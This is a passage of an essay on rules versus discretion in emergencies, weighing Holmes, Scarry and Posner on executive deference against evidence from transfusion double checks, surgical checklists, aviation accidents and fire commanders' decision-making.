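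Rivalry plays no part in the transfusion story, so it doesn't support this argument. The argument is plausible but has an obvious weakness. People who enjoy exposing a rival's real mistakes may also enjoy inventing false ones, and elected politicians may say nothing if voters are frightened. Holmes himself notes one mistake that the other branches can hardly correct. Quoting the political scientist Clinton Rossiter, he concedes that the United States has no satisfactory way to replace an incompetent president in the middle of a crisis, whereas a country with a cabinet system can replace its prime minister.

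### Scarry on habit

Elaine Scarry's *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion from different examples. Scarry, who teaches at Harvard, worries mainly about nuclear weapons, which let a single leader kill millions of people without consulting anyone. She believes governments have persuaded their citizens that people can either think or act in an emergency, and that because someone must act, the thinking has to stop. She calls this a "spurious claim" in an interview excerpted in The Rumpus' *Emergency Thinking* (2011).

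According to Scarry, people do think in emergencies, but they fail to recognise it because much of their thinking takes the form of habit. Hadfield (2011) explains this view in a review also titled *Thinking in an Emergency*. Scarry's simplest example is CPR, which keeps a person alive by hand when the heart has stopped. When a stranger collapses, someone trained in CPR starts work without looking around for an expert. She relies on decisions that she and her teachers made long before.

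Communities can prepare in the same way. Honig (2014), in *Three Models of Emergency Politics*, describes Scarry's example of mutual-aid contracts in Saskatchewan, Canada, where communities agree in advance to help each other in a flood, fire or drought. The contracts specify who will bring which tool, since otherwise everyone might bring a shovel and nobody a rope. The communities also hold training exercises every year. Scarry's largest example is Switzerland, which set out to provide nuclear shelters for all its inhabitants. The United States decided that this was impractical for its population, but built elaborate shelters for its leaders.

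Holmes and Scarry value preparation for somewhat different reasons. Holmes thinks rules mainly protect responders from thinking badly under stress, while Scarry sees a good habit as thinking done in advance. She also wants to prepare the whole population, whereas Holmes writes mostly about professionals. She therefore notices, as Holmes does not, that in a nuclear alert the president could reach a shelter only if ordinary drivers pulled over to let the convoy through. Nobody has asked those drivers to agree to the plan or trained them for it.

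Scarry's fourth example is the constitutional requirement that Congress authorise a war, and here she makes much the same leap as Holmes. CPR training removes hesitation, whereas the requirement to consult Congress creates it, as Scarry says the Constitution intended. Because the two have opposite effects on speed, the success of CPR is no evidence for the rule about war, even if both are called habits. Hadfield quotes Scarry's partial answer, that every peacetime debate in Congress, however trivial, is a rehearsal for the debate about going to war. Such rehearsal may well make Congress better at debating, but it would not help much if a missile were due to land in half an hour.

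Habits can also be bad. *Thinking in an Emergency, by Elaine Scarry* (Frykholm, 2012) reports Scarry's view that people will always fall back on some habit in an emergency, and that the only question is whether it will serve them well. This is a reason to train people, but it also means that thorough training for the wrong emergency could do harm. Frykholm finds Scarry less convincing on politics. Scarry predicts that if the government rehearsed the president's escape in public, the unfairness would add to the pressure to abolish the country's nuclear arsenal, but Frykholm thinks people would be more likely to argue about the traffic.

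Honig adds two cases of her own. The first is the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, after which everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. Honig gives much of the credit to an emergency plan that spread the injured among the area's hospitals so that none was overwhelmed. Boston was also fortunate that the bombs went off near a medical tent and several major trauma centres. Even so, the case suggests that an unexpected attack may call for a fairly familiar response, because planners could prepare for many wounded people arriving at once without foreseeing the bombing.

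The other case is AIDS in the 1980s, when the danger was new and waiting was deadly. Activists in ACT UP protested that the normal procedures for testing drugs were too slow for people who were already dying, and demanded that researchers open their trials to them. The people asking for an exception to the rules were the ones in most danger, and they clearly didn't underestimate the threat. But they weren't asking for officials to have unlimited discretion either. They taught themselves the science of drug development, and demanded and won a say in how the trials were run.

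## The case for executive discretion

Like the AIDS activists, Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *Terror in the Balance*, would relax normal procedures in an emergency, but they would give outsiders little say. They want to give the executive wide latitude to adjust policies and liberties, and they think judges should not second-guess its security policy or block it on constitutional grounds. Judges would uphold any measure with a rational basis, so the government would almost always win, as it generally has at the height of past emergencies.

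The deference thesis concerns who should make decisions. In *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, a reply to Holmes written about ten years after the attacks, Eric Posner points out that someone could dislike particular Bush policies and still think Congress and the courts should not have tried to block them. The executive is a hierarchy, so it can act decisively and keep secrets, and it commands people with training and experience in countering threats. Legislators and judges may offer good ideas, but Posner thinks giving them the power to block the executive would hamper it unacceptably. He also thinks critics exaggerate the risk of abuse, because presidents have strong political reasons to serve the public. Presidents can hide what they do about terrorism, but they can't hide an attack that kills civilians, although a year without such an attack is only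 weak evidence that their policies are working.

Posner and Vermeule's thesis depends on comparing executives with courts. *Foolish Deference*, the Brennan Center's critical review of their book, summarizes their argument as saying that executives make mistakes, but no more often in a crisis than at other times, whereas courts are more likely to strike the wrong balance in a crisis. A list of the Bush administration's blunders can't refute this, because Posner and Vermeule never claim that executives decide well.

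Posner and Vermeule also describe a frontier between security and liberty. A government below the frontier can change its policies and gain more of both, but a government on it can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. A contributor to Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) called the existence of the frontier "unassailable", and Vermeule (2014) maintains in *Security and Liberty* that none of the many critiques undermines it. That seems right, but mainly because the claim is close to a definition. The factual question is whether governments in emergencies have reached the frontier. Posner and Vermeule doubt that the United States can still improve both by much. Holmes's argument implies that it can, since jailing an innocent man on the word of a paid informer reduces liberty and also wastes an interrogator's time.

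### Rules for routine dangers

Posner mainly objects that Holmes gets the normal analysis of rules backwards. That analysis owes much to *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to decide the right answer in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply, because somebody has to weigh all the circumstances each time. Rules therefore suit situations that come up thousands of times, because lawmakers do the work once and the result applies to every case. Standards suit unusual situations, because lawmakers would probably be wasting their effort if they wrote a good rule for something that may never happen.

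Rules also produce errors by design, because people following them must ignore some facts that matter. Posner gives the example of a novice driver who keeps to the speed limit but is still driving carelessly, because the road is crowded, it is night and the weather is bad.

Posner concedes that many security threats follow patterns. When a gunman takes a hostage, the police clear the area and make contact with him, and some officers get orders as simple as letting nobody cross a line. But hostage-takers differ, so the police leave the use of force to the discretion of their most experienced people. September 11 was much less familiar. Officials didn't know how many more al-Qaeda members were in the country, what they planned or how much support they had. According to Posner, protocols were worthless because nothing like the attack had happened before, and the government could only improvise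 under the vague standard of protecting the public while preserving civil liberties as far as possible.

This is persuasive about the first hours and days, but many of the later decisions were not unique, even if the attack was. The government had to decide again and again whether to hold a particular person or believe a particular informer, and Kaplow's analysis favours writing a rule for decisions that recur this often. Posner comes close to admitting this in a footnote, where he says that if al-Qaeda attacked the United States again "tomorrow", the argument for deference would be weaker, because the government knew more about al-Qaeda than it had ten years earlier. So deference should shrink as a danger becomes familiar, but Posner doesn't explain who would announce that it should, and the executive has little reason to do so. Ackerman's requirement of rising majorities would at least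 force legislators to consider the question.

The Georgetown law professor David Cole sees a different problem with vague standards. *The Poverty of Posner's Pragmatism* (Cole, 2007) reviews a book by Richard Posner, Eric's father, who wanted judges to weigh the costs and benefits of each security measure. Cole objects that rights almost always lose when they are weighed against a catastrophic attack. The weighing also requires facts that officials don't have. An interrogator can't balance the harm of coercion against the value of the information, because he won't know what the information is worth until he gets it. Cole would hold to the rules instead, writing that "precommitments are most essential when we feel most compelled to break them."

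Eric Posner could answer that officials also feel compelled to break a rule when the rule is wrong for the situation, and Cole's maxim doesn't help them recognize when it is. But Cole's objection does show that a standard is more accurate than a rule only if the people who apply it can judge the relevant facts reasonably well, and frightened people often can't.

### When a protocol allows exceptions

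Posner concludes that medical protocols are usually presumptions, less strict than Holmes suggests. Holmes treats "always wash your hands" as an absolute rule, but Posner asks what happens if the tap water is contaminated or the patient is allergic to the only soap. He says a hospital whose staff followed the rule anyway would be sued, "and rightly so". Workers who want to hurt their employer without striking sometimes "work to rule", obeying every instruction literally, and very little gets done.

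Holmes also thinks responders shouldn't follow rules slavishly, and he reads legal rights as presumptions, so he and Posner are closer here than Posner implies. They differ over who may decide that a presumption doesn't apply. Posner's own example is awkward for him, because hospital staff who choose badly between the protocol and their own judgement may have to defend the choice in court, whereas under the deference thesis a president who set aside a legal presumption would rarely have to do so.

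A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when exceptions are worth having. Suppose the loss is 1 if officials follow a rule that fits the situation, 10 if they follow a rule that doesn't, and 4 if they use their discretion instead, whether or not the rule fits. If the rule fits with probability *p*, following it strictly has an expected loss of *p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is lower than the loss from discretion only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

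Now suppose officials treat the rule as a presumption, using discretion only when they think the rule doesn't fit. If they spot 80 per cent of the cases it doesn't fit but wrongly override it in 20 per cent of the cases it does, they lose an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 when the rule fits and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 when it doesn't. If the rule fits half the time, the average loss is 3.4, which is better than under either the strict rule (5.5) or discretion (4). If officials instead spot only 50 per cent of the cases the rule doesn't fit and wrongly override it in 50 per cent of the cases it does, their judgement is no better than a coin toss, and the average loss rises to 4.75.

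| How often the rule fits | Strict rule | Presumption, 80% spotted and 20% wrongly overridden | Presumption, 50% and 50% | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.45 | 1.78 | 2.73 | 4 |
| 80% | 2.80 | 2.32 | 3.40 | 4 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 3.40 | 4.75 | 4 |
| 20% | 8.20 | 4.48 | 6.10 | 4 |

With these numbers, the best approach depends on how familiar the danger is. A strict rule works best when it nearly always fits, as with the blood check, because officials who are allowed to make exceptions will sometimes make foolish ones. Discretion works best when the rule rarely fits, which supports Posner's view of the days after September 11. Between these extremes, a presumption works best if the people using it have good judgement, in which case it beats discretion whenever the rule fits more than one time in three. If they have no idea when the rule fits, a presumption is a mixture of the strict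 rule and discretion and can never beat the better of the two.

The model assumes that the loss from discretion stays at 4 whoever is deciding. This favors discretion, because officials who are too frightened to notice that a rule doesn't fit will probably also improvise badly. Other simplifications favor rules. The model ignores the time it takes to work out whether a rule fits, and it assumes that everyone knows roughly how often it will.

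The most serious omission from this comparison of rules and standards is second-order rules, on which Holmes mostly relies for new dangers. A duty to hear a dissenting expert, for example, could reduce the loss from discretion itself. If consultation cut the loss from 4 to 3 and the delay added 0.5, officials would do better to consult even if no first-order rule fitted, but if the delay added 1.5, they would do worse. Posner's argument can't settle which figure is more realistic, because it includes little about how officials should apply a standard.

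### Writing new rules under threat

Holmes argues that if old rules don't fit new dangers, governments can consult Congress and write better ones once the immediate crisis is over. Posner doubts that they have time. He argues that doctors can write protocols long before the patient arrives, but after September 11 the government had to develop rules and apply them at the same time. It was reasonable to fear further plots, and the anthrax letters that autumn raised the possibility of deadlier weapons than hijacked aircraft. Posner thinks that if Congress has to vote during an emergency, it will either fail to act or pass a bill that it hasn't written, debated or even read.

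His example, the law that authorised the rescue of American banks in 2008, isn't a very good one. The Treasury's first draft would have stopped any court from reviewing how the Treasury spent the money. Within two weeks of receiving that draft, Congress passed a law that restored some judicial review and created a special inspector general. Many members probably didn't read the whole bill, but Congress added checks without much delay.

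Posner's argument from secrecy is harder to answer. Terrorists benefit from knowing how the government will spy on or question them, whereas patients have no reason to outwit a medical protocol. Doctors can also base their protocols on published research, while counterterrorism policy depends on secret information. A proposal that looks sensible to the public may be pointless if the government is already doing something else in secret. Posner therefore thinks Congress could have contributed little to counterterrorism tactics, just as it contributes little to decisions about where to bomb in an ordinary war. Holmes worries that officials who consult only each other will fall into groupthink, but Posner replies that countries accept this risk in ordinary wars for the sake of secrecy.

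Posner's analogy with bombing suggests the limits of his argument. Congress does not choose targets, but it can pass laws about how the armed forces treat prisoners. Deciding how much evidence the government needs to hold someone for a year is more like setting rules for prisoners' treatment, and a terrorist gains little from knowing the answer. Reviewers can also work in secret. The congressional intelligence committees often meet behind closed doors, and a special court has considered requests for foreign intelligence surveillance in secret since 1978.

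Urgency also can't explain why the Bush administration kept avoiding Congress later on. Marc Landy, a political scientist who defends much of what Bush did, describes one meeting in *Terror and the Executive* (2010), drawing on Jack Goldsmith's memoir. At the time of the meeting, Goldsmith ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice. The Supreme Court had just agreed to hear the case of Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan in 2001. Goldsmith suggested asking Congress to approve the detention programme, and State and Defense Department representatives supported him. Vice President Cheney's counsel, David Addington, opposed the idea and won. Goldsmith recalls that whenever someone proposed going to Congress, Addington would ask, "Do we have the legal power to do it ourselves?"

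Landy thinks this hurt the president. Congress had given Bush most of what he asked for, and its approval would have made it harder for the Supreme Court to rule against the programme. Instead the administration went to Congress only after losing in court, when its position was weaker. Landy's account is good evidence that consulting a legislature can add to a president's power, especially since Landy thinks the judges were the worst offenders in these disputes. It is weaker evidence that Congress would have made the detention decisions wiser.

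### Rules for interrogators, discretion for the president

Posner also argues that Holmes confuses agents, who can follow rules, with the principal, who has to write them. In his view, the Bush administration was as "protocol-happy" as any other institution, but it applied the protocols to its subordinates and not to itself. His example is a leaked 2002 memo on waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The memo gives the approximate size of the bench and the height from which to pour the water. The interrogator may restrict the prisoner's breathing for 20 to 40 seconds and must then let him take three or four full breaths. According to Landy, the memos released in 2009 also limited sessions to two a day, required a physician and a psychologist to be present, and reserved the technique for cases in which the CIA had credible intelligence of an imminent attack.

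So the administration did not simply abandon rules, but the example can also support Holmes. A rule about how long to pour water may keep an interrogator from killing a prisoner by accident, but it doesn't establish whether waterboarding is a good way to get the truth, or whether the prisoner knows anything. Similarly, two nurses can carefully check a patient's blood type and still give a transfusion the patient doesn't need. The rule about imminent attacks at least limits when interrogators may use waterboarding, but if the CIA decides whether its own intelligence is credible, nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes.

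Posner thinks that the executive has to remain free to change its rules because some of them will be wrong. He notes that doctors would be foolish to write emergency protocols that nobody could ever revise. That is true, but few people propose such rules, and the usual proposal is that the president shouldn't be able to revise certain rules alone. Hospital managers, too, can change many of their own protocols but still have to answer to regulators and courts. In his conclusion, Posner accepts that a president may rationally bind himself, "albeit with difficulty". He denies, however, that subordinates can bind a president who no longer wants to be bound.

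### What reviewers can know

Even a willing reviewer may not know enough to help. Posner says that judges lack experience in national security and that the government won't give them the facts they need because it fears leaks. Cole (2003), in *Judging the Next Emergency*, agrees that courts usually do badly at the height of a crisis, and adds that judges share the public's fears and tend to identify with the government. They also worry that a president will defy them, as Lincoln did in 1861 when the chief justice ruled against his suspension of habeas corpus. Above all, they fear that people will die because of their rulings. One judge, hearing a case about secret immigration hearings after September 11, said in court that he couldn't erase the second plane from his mind.

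The worst failure Cole describes is *Korematsu* (1944), in which the Supreme Court accepted the military's reasons for interning Japanese Americans. The executive had concealed its own doubts about the threat, and about forty years later lower courts overturned convictions because of that concealment. Posner could cite the case as proof that judicial review adds little in an emergency. His critics could reply that review failed because the executive controlled the evidence. Both points seem correct, and the second is a reason to require the executive to disclose more of its evidence.

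Landy, Posner and Holmes disagree about who should have the burden of proof. Landy thinks that neither Congress nor the courts should overrule a president unless they can show that he is failing in his duties and can offer a better way to fulfil them. Posner says that they should "presumptively" defer. Holmes would require the state to justify holding a suspect. The burden matters because usually only the executive has the relevant secrets. If critics have to prove that a measure is unnecessary, the executive can win by keeping quiet. If the executive has to prove that the measure is necessary, it has a reason to disclose its evidence, at least to a judge in a closed courtroom. But it may sometimes lose a good case because it doesn't dare reveal the evidence.

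Cole defends the courts mainly by arguing that they often correct mistakes after an emergency, when people are calmer, and that their rulings limit what the government can do next time. During the First World War, American courts convicted more than a thousand people for speaking against the war or the draft, and the Supreme Court overturned none of the convictions. Over the following decades, it developed a test that strongly protects such speech. If Cole is right, courts can develop rules between emergencies even if Posner is right that nobody can do it well during one. But these rulings reflect the mistakes of the last crisis, and Cole values them mainly because they protect liberty. They may not help a government respond to a different kind of threat, such as an anthrax attack.

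### The president's own lawyers

If outsiders can't keep secrets or act quickly enough, perhaps insiders can review decisions instead. Goldsmith thinks the Office of Legal Counsel can constrain a president in this way, while Ackerman thinks it is a rubber stamp. Posner rejects both views and argues that the office enables presidents to do things they could not otherwise do.

Posner imagines two surveillance policies, one barely legal and the other barely illegal. Congress can't easily tell which is which, so it resists both. If a credible legal office approves the legal policy, much of the opposition disappears and the president can go ahead. The office may also declare the other policy illegal, making it harder to pursue. But the president can choose when to ask for advice and which opinions to publish, so he will use the office only if he expects it to help him on average. Posner compares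 this to contract law, which restricts a borrower later but lets him get the loan.

The evidence is thin. Trevor Morrison, another law professor, found that 79 per cent of the office's written opinions approved the president's position, 13 per cent disapproved and the rest were mixed. The office usually gives bad news orally, so the written record probably makes it look more compliant than it is. On national security, Posner could find only four documented, unclassified refusals. They include the 2004 dispute over surveillance, in which senior officials threatened to resign, and the office's refusal in 2011 to endorse continued military action in Libya. President Obama followed other lawyers' advice and continued the action. Posner admits that the record as a whole fits the view that the office weakly constrains the president about as well as the view that it weakly enables him.

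Posner finds more support for his view in the office's opinions on military interventions. In 1994 it argued that sending troops to Haiti would not be a war, partly because Haiti's legitimate government had agreed and partly because there was little risk of sustained fighting. In Bosnia in 1995 the risk was no longer negligible, so the office relied on the parties' consent. Serbia plainly hadn't consented to the 1999 bombing, so the office relied instead on Congress's vote to fund the campaign, although under the War Powers Resolution voting funds doesn't count as authorising a war. Posner doubts that an office that simply approved whatever presidents wanted would have made such elaborate arguments. It seems to have been trying to preserve some of the credibility that made it useful to presidents.

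Posner's own argument suggests that the office can enable a president only if it also constrains him, though Posner treats enabling and constraining as opposites. The borrower gets his loan because the court would make him repay it. Similarly, the office's approval is useful to the president only if the office sometimes refuses and its refusal harms him in some way. This is close to Schelling's point about the right to be sued, and to Holmes's claim that limits can make a government stronger. It also creates a difficulty for the deference thesis, because an internal check of this kind seems to depend on external ones. A president needs his lawyers' approval mainly because Congress, the courts and the public might otherwise resist him. If Congress and the courts routinely deferred, he would have less use for credible advice and less reason to listen to it.

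Ackerman would give the office's role to a more independent tribunal inside the executive branch. Posner objects that such a tribunal would either apply the law honestly and obstruct policies the country needs, or make policy it had no right to make. This is a dilemma if the law consists of first-order rules written for normal times. But a tribunal could also enforce second-order rules by checking whether officials had heard the prisoner's side, consulted the State Department and written down their reasons, without deciding whether the policy was wise. However, officials might go through these steps without listening, and a tribunal that tried to judge whether they had listened would soon be judging the policy too.

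## Trials and accident investigations: medicine, aviation and firefighting

Nurses can go through the motions of a double check without checking anything, just as officials can consult people without listening to them. Medical researchers have studied nurses' double checks for decades, sometimes in randomised trials, so hospitals are the best place to test Holmes's analogy, starting with his own example.

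### What a second nurse adds

The transfusion script that Holmes saw two nurses follow is part of a system with a very good record. British hospitals give a patient blood of an incompatible group about once in every 360,000 units (0.28 per 100,000), according to *Headline Data* (Narayan, Hughes and Poles, 2026). But laboratory staff and porters also help prevent these errors, and researchers have struggled to show how much the second nurse contributes.

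Most of the research concerns medicines. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) covers 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses double-checked. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines when two nurses checked them and 2.98 when one did. If that difference is real, a hospital needs about 1,160 second checks to prevent one error.

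The evidence on blood is thinner still. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that let one nurse check items that had required two nurses, including blood products. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the year before. These numbers are far too small to show whether the change affected safety. There is little proof that double checking works, but nobody has shown that it fails. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agrees that good studies are lacking, but still defends double checks if hospitals use them judiciously.

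How well double-checking works may depend largely on whether the second nurse really checks. In a "primed" check, the second nurse already knows what the first one found. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses give medicines to children and found that primed checks were very common and no better than having one nurse check alone. Blood checks have the same problem. The National Comparative Audit of Blood Transfusion's *National Comparative Audit of Bedside Transfusion Practice 2024 (Re-audit)* (2024) covers 2,918 transfusions that auditors watched staff give in British hospitals. In 47 per cent of the two-person checks, the two people did not check independently. Some nurses had heard of independent checking but couldn't explain it. The table shows how often staff took three of the required steps.

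| | One person | Two people together | Two people independently (at least one did it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the patient's name and date of birth | 93.3% | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| Confirmed that the blood group suited the patient | 93.6% | 96.0% | 99.2% |
| Inspected the bag for damage | 93.9% | 84.3% | 94.5% |

Two people checking together asked the patient's name slightly less often than one person alone, perhaps because each relied on the other. They did better than one person on the blood group but much worse on the bag. Pairs who checked independently did best on all three steps. Hospitals chose their own methods, however, so better-run wards may explain part of the difference.

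Even those pairs were less independent than the name suggests. Each person asked the patient's name about 95 per cent of the time. Both failed to ask in 1.4 per cent of transfusions, six times as often as they would have if their lapses had been unconnected (about 0.2 per cent). Two nurses on the same ward work in the same noise and hurry, and may both feel sure they know the patient. A minister and the lawyers who advise him can have much the same problem after an attack.

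*Incorrect Blood Component Transfused (IBCT)* (Swarbrick, Tuckley and Wroe, 2026) describes 53 cases from 2025 in which errors outside the laboratory led to a patient in a British hospital getting the wrong blood component. In 31 of them, staff had used a checklist and still missed the error. These cases are all failures, so we can't use them to work out how often checklists fail. In one case, a porter brought blood for two patients on the same ward. Staff checked both units at the nurses' station instead of at the bedside, and each patient got the other's blood. In another, tired night staff rushing to finish before the day shift arrived skipped the bedside check, although the transfusion wasn't urgent.

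This is a difficulty for Holmes, because the stress he wants rules to guard against also makes people skip the rules. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses drop the second check when they are interrupted or busy, when no colleague is free, or when the risk seems low. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation from December 2025, staff who were supposed to double-check an opioid carried out a median of one of seven items.

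Comparing a blood sample with an earlier record of the patient's blood group does seem to catch many errors. Narayan, Hughes and Poles report that from 2016 to 2025 British hospitals recorded 37 transfusions of incompatible red cells and 2,949 near misses that could have led to one. Most of the near misses began when someone labelled one patient's blood sample with another patient's name, and laboratories would never have noticed many of them without the earlier record. Laboratory staff didn't have to be more careful than the nurses, because they had separate evidence. A court that sees only what the executive chooses to show it is more like the second nurse in a primed check.

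The wording of a rule also explains less about its results than one might expect. Mirrione-Savin, Aghili Pour and colleagues compared France, Germany and the UK in *Frequencies and causes of ABO-incompatible red cell transfusions*. French and German staff both check the patient's identity and test the blood at the bedside, yet Germany had 0.71 incompatible transfusions per 100,000 units and France had 0.19. Differences in reporting may account for some of that gap, but the UK doesn't require the bedside test, and its rate was much closer to France's than Germany's was.

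### Checklists in a simulated crisis

The evidence for rules is much better when a team has to remember many steps at once. In 1924 a Philadelphia surgeon, William Wayne Babcock, proposed hanging a list of steps for cardiac arrest on the operating-room wall and drilling the staff in it, but the idea hardly spread for sixty years. *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial that did most to revive it, which the same team first published in 2013. Seventeen operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals went through 106 simulated emergencies, such as massive bleeding and cardiac arrest. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Doctors then watched videos of the simulations and marked which of 47 key steps the teams had carried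 out.

Teams missed 6 per cent of the steps with checklists and 23 per cent without, and every team did better with them. This strongly supports Holmes's claim that urgency favours rules, since the teams were trained professionals with seconds or minutes to act. Some of the checklists even covered unexplained problems, such as a sudden fall in blood pressure, by listing possible causes to work through. But the trial measured missed steps rather than survival. Every emergency in it also had a matching checklist, so it didn't test what happens when a team picks up the wrong one.

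In *A simulation-based pilot study of crisis checklists in the emergency department*, checklists again helped teams follow standard procedures. But in one of twelve runs, the person reading the checklists opened the wrong one and took 161 seconds to change to the right one, a delay that could be fatal during a real cardiac arrest. In the Boston trial, some participants started with the checklists but stopped using them later in the crisis.

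A randomised trial in primary care, *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, found that checklists did not improve performance. The researchers suggest that a checklist may not help with a step that staff already know by heart, such as chest compressions, or with one that depends on first noticing the problem. Some teams also lost time because they couldn't connect their own oxygen equipment, which a checklist can't make up for.

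### One checklist, two results

Checklists for routine operations have a longer record with real patients. With the World Health Organization's version, the surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Alex Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals in eight countries introduced it. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The study had no comparison group, so the checklist's effect can't be separated from that of anything else that improved in those months.

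Ontario then had nearly all its hospitals adopt surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (David Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations from before and after the change. Deaths fell from 0.71 per cent to 0.65 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain, and complications hardly changed. The result is compatible with a worthwhile fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with a fall close to the halving that Haynes found.

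One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals were already fairly safe. Another is that many teams ticked the boxes without talking to each other, although the hospitals reported almost perfect compliance. There is some evidence that the checklist helps when hospitals make a serious effort to use it. Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced it one department at a time, in random order, in two Norwegian hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9 per cent to 11.5 per cent (*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, 2015).

 

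The box-ticking explanation is plausible, but like Holmes's remark about the Iraq vote, it could excuse any failure. Ontario may still be the more useful case for anyone deciding whether to impose a rule, because a government that orders people to adopt a procedure can't make them take it seriously.

### Three cockpits

Airlines can't run trials on real emergencies, but investigators reconstruct accidents in great detail. Pilots also send NASA confidential reports of their own close calls. Barbara Burian and Immanuel Barshi studied 107 of these reports in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (2003). They classed 22 as textbook emergencies, which closely matched a checklist and the crew's training. Crews handled 86 per cent of these well, but only 7 per cent of the other 85. Pilots choose what to report, so these figures don't describe flying in general. Still, the gap is large, and it fits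 Posner's view that protocols suit familiar dangers. It doesn't show that crews would have done better without protocols.

In January 2009 US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The pilots had about three and a half minutes. Their checklist for a double engine failure assumed an aircraft at cruising height with plenty of time, and the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, got through about a third of it. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit within seconds, a step further down the checklist than the crew got. The US National Transportation Safety Board judged his decision critical because it kept electrical power on and the flight controls working normally. Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River and all 155 people survived.

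The crew relied on rules as well as discretion. Skiles worked through the checklist while Sullenberger flew, and both were following a rule about how to divide the work. Near the end, Sullenberger asked Skiles whether he had any ideas, and Skiles said he hadn't. There was time for a second opinion even in a sudden, unfamiliar emergency, because the exchange took about two seconds and Skiles was sitting in the next seat.

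The pilots of Swissair Flight 111 had more time, but they didn't know how much. In September 1998, flying from New York to Geneva, they noticed an unusual smell in the cockpit. About four minutes later they asked to divert, and soon headed for Halifax in Canada. They then turned away from the airport to dump fuel and began the checklist for smoke of unknown origin. The aircraft crashed about 21 minutes after they noticed the smell, killing all 229 people on board.

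Canada's Transportation Safety Board calculated that the fire spread too fast for the pilots to reach the runway in time, even if they had started the fastest possible descent when they first asked to divert. The checklist therefore probably didn't cause any deaths that night, but the Board thought it could have in a slower fire. The checklist could take 20 to 30 minutes to complete and left landing until the end. In earlier in-flight fires that the Board reviewed, crews had between 5 and 35 minutes from the first sign of fire to the crash or forced landing. The industry later redesigned its smoke checklists so that pilots consider diverting at the start.

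In November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst soon after take-off from Singapore, and fragments tore through the wing. The aircraft's computers produced dozens of warnings, many with a procedure attached. The crew first confirmed that they could still control the aircraft, then held near the airport and spent about 50 minutes on the procedures. They didn't carry out all of them, and decided against transferring fuel, for example, because they couldn't tell whether the fuel system was intact. They landed safely, and none of the 469 people on board were injured. They were also lucky to have five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual two or three.

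A crew that took 50 minutes over its procedures on Flight 1549 would have hit the water long before finishing, and a crew that landed the Qantas aircraft at once might have run off the runway. A crew first needs to estimate how long it has. Pilots learn an order of priorities for this purpose: keep the aircraft flying, then decide where to go, then talk to people on the ground. This second-order rule works even in emergencies nobody has described. It partly fills the gap that Holmes left for dangers that are both sudden and new, because crews can rehearse a way of deciding before they know what the emergency will be.

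American law also explicitly lets a captain break any of the general flight rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency demands. The captain must explain the decision in writing if the regulator asks. The National Academies' *Suspend Protocol Strategically* (2026), a guide for heads of American transport departments, similarly advises reviewing any protocol that a leader suspends, and adds that agency leaders can't suspend laws. The guide offers advice rather than evidence, but it shows that presumptions can work even when the person in charge can't set them aside without review.

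### How fire commanders decide

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein set out to learn how fire commanders choose between options when they have almost no time. He expected them to compare two or three. The commanders told him that they hardly ever compared options, and many denied making decisions. In *Sources of Power* (1998), he reports that they relied on recognition at about 80 per cent of the decision points he studied.

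Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making. An experienced commander recognizes a fire as a familiar type, so she knows which signs to watch, what ought to happen next and what usually works. She imagines carrying out the usual response in this particular building and goes ahead unless she sees a serious problem, in which case she adjusts the plan or turns to the next option that comes to mind. She takes the first option she expects to work rather than looking for the best one, which is sensible when the fire is growing while she thinks.

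Commanders can also use recognition to detect that something is wrong. Klein describes a lieutenant who took his crew into a house to fight what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed moments later. The main fire was in a basement that he didn't know existed. The results of the numerical model of presumptions depended on how often officials notice that a rule doesn't fit. This lieutenant noticed that something was wrong because he had seen enough kitchen fires to know what one should feel like.

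Most of Klein's evidence comes from commanders' own accounts of past fires, which may be tidier than the events were. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), he and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, agreed that people should trust such intuitions only under two conditions. The situation must contain learnable patterns, and the person must have had long practice with quick and clear feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions, but people who make long-term political forecasts generally don't. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence is a poor guide, since people without expertise can feel just as sure.

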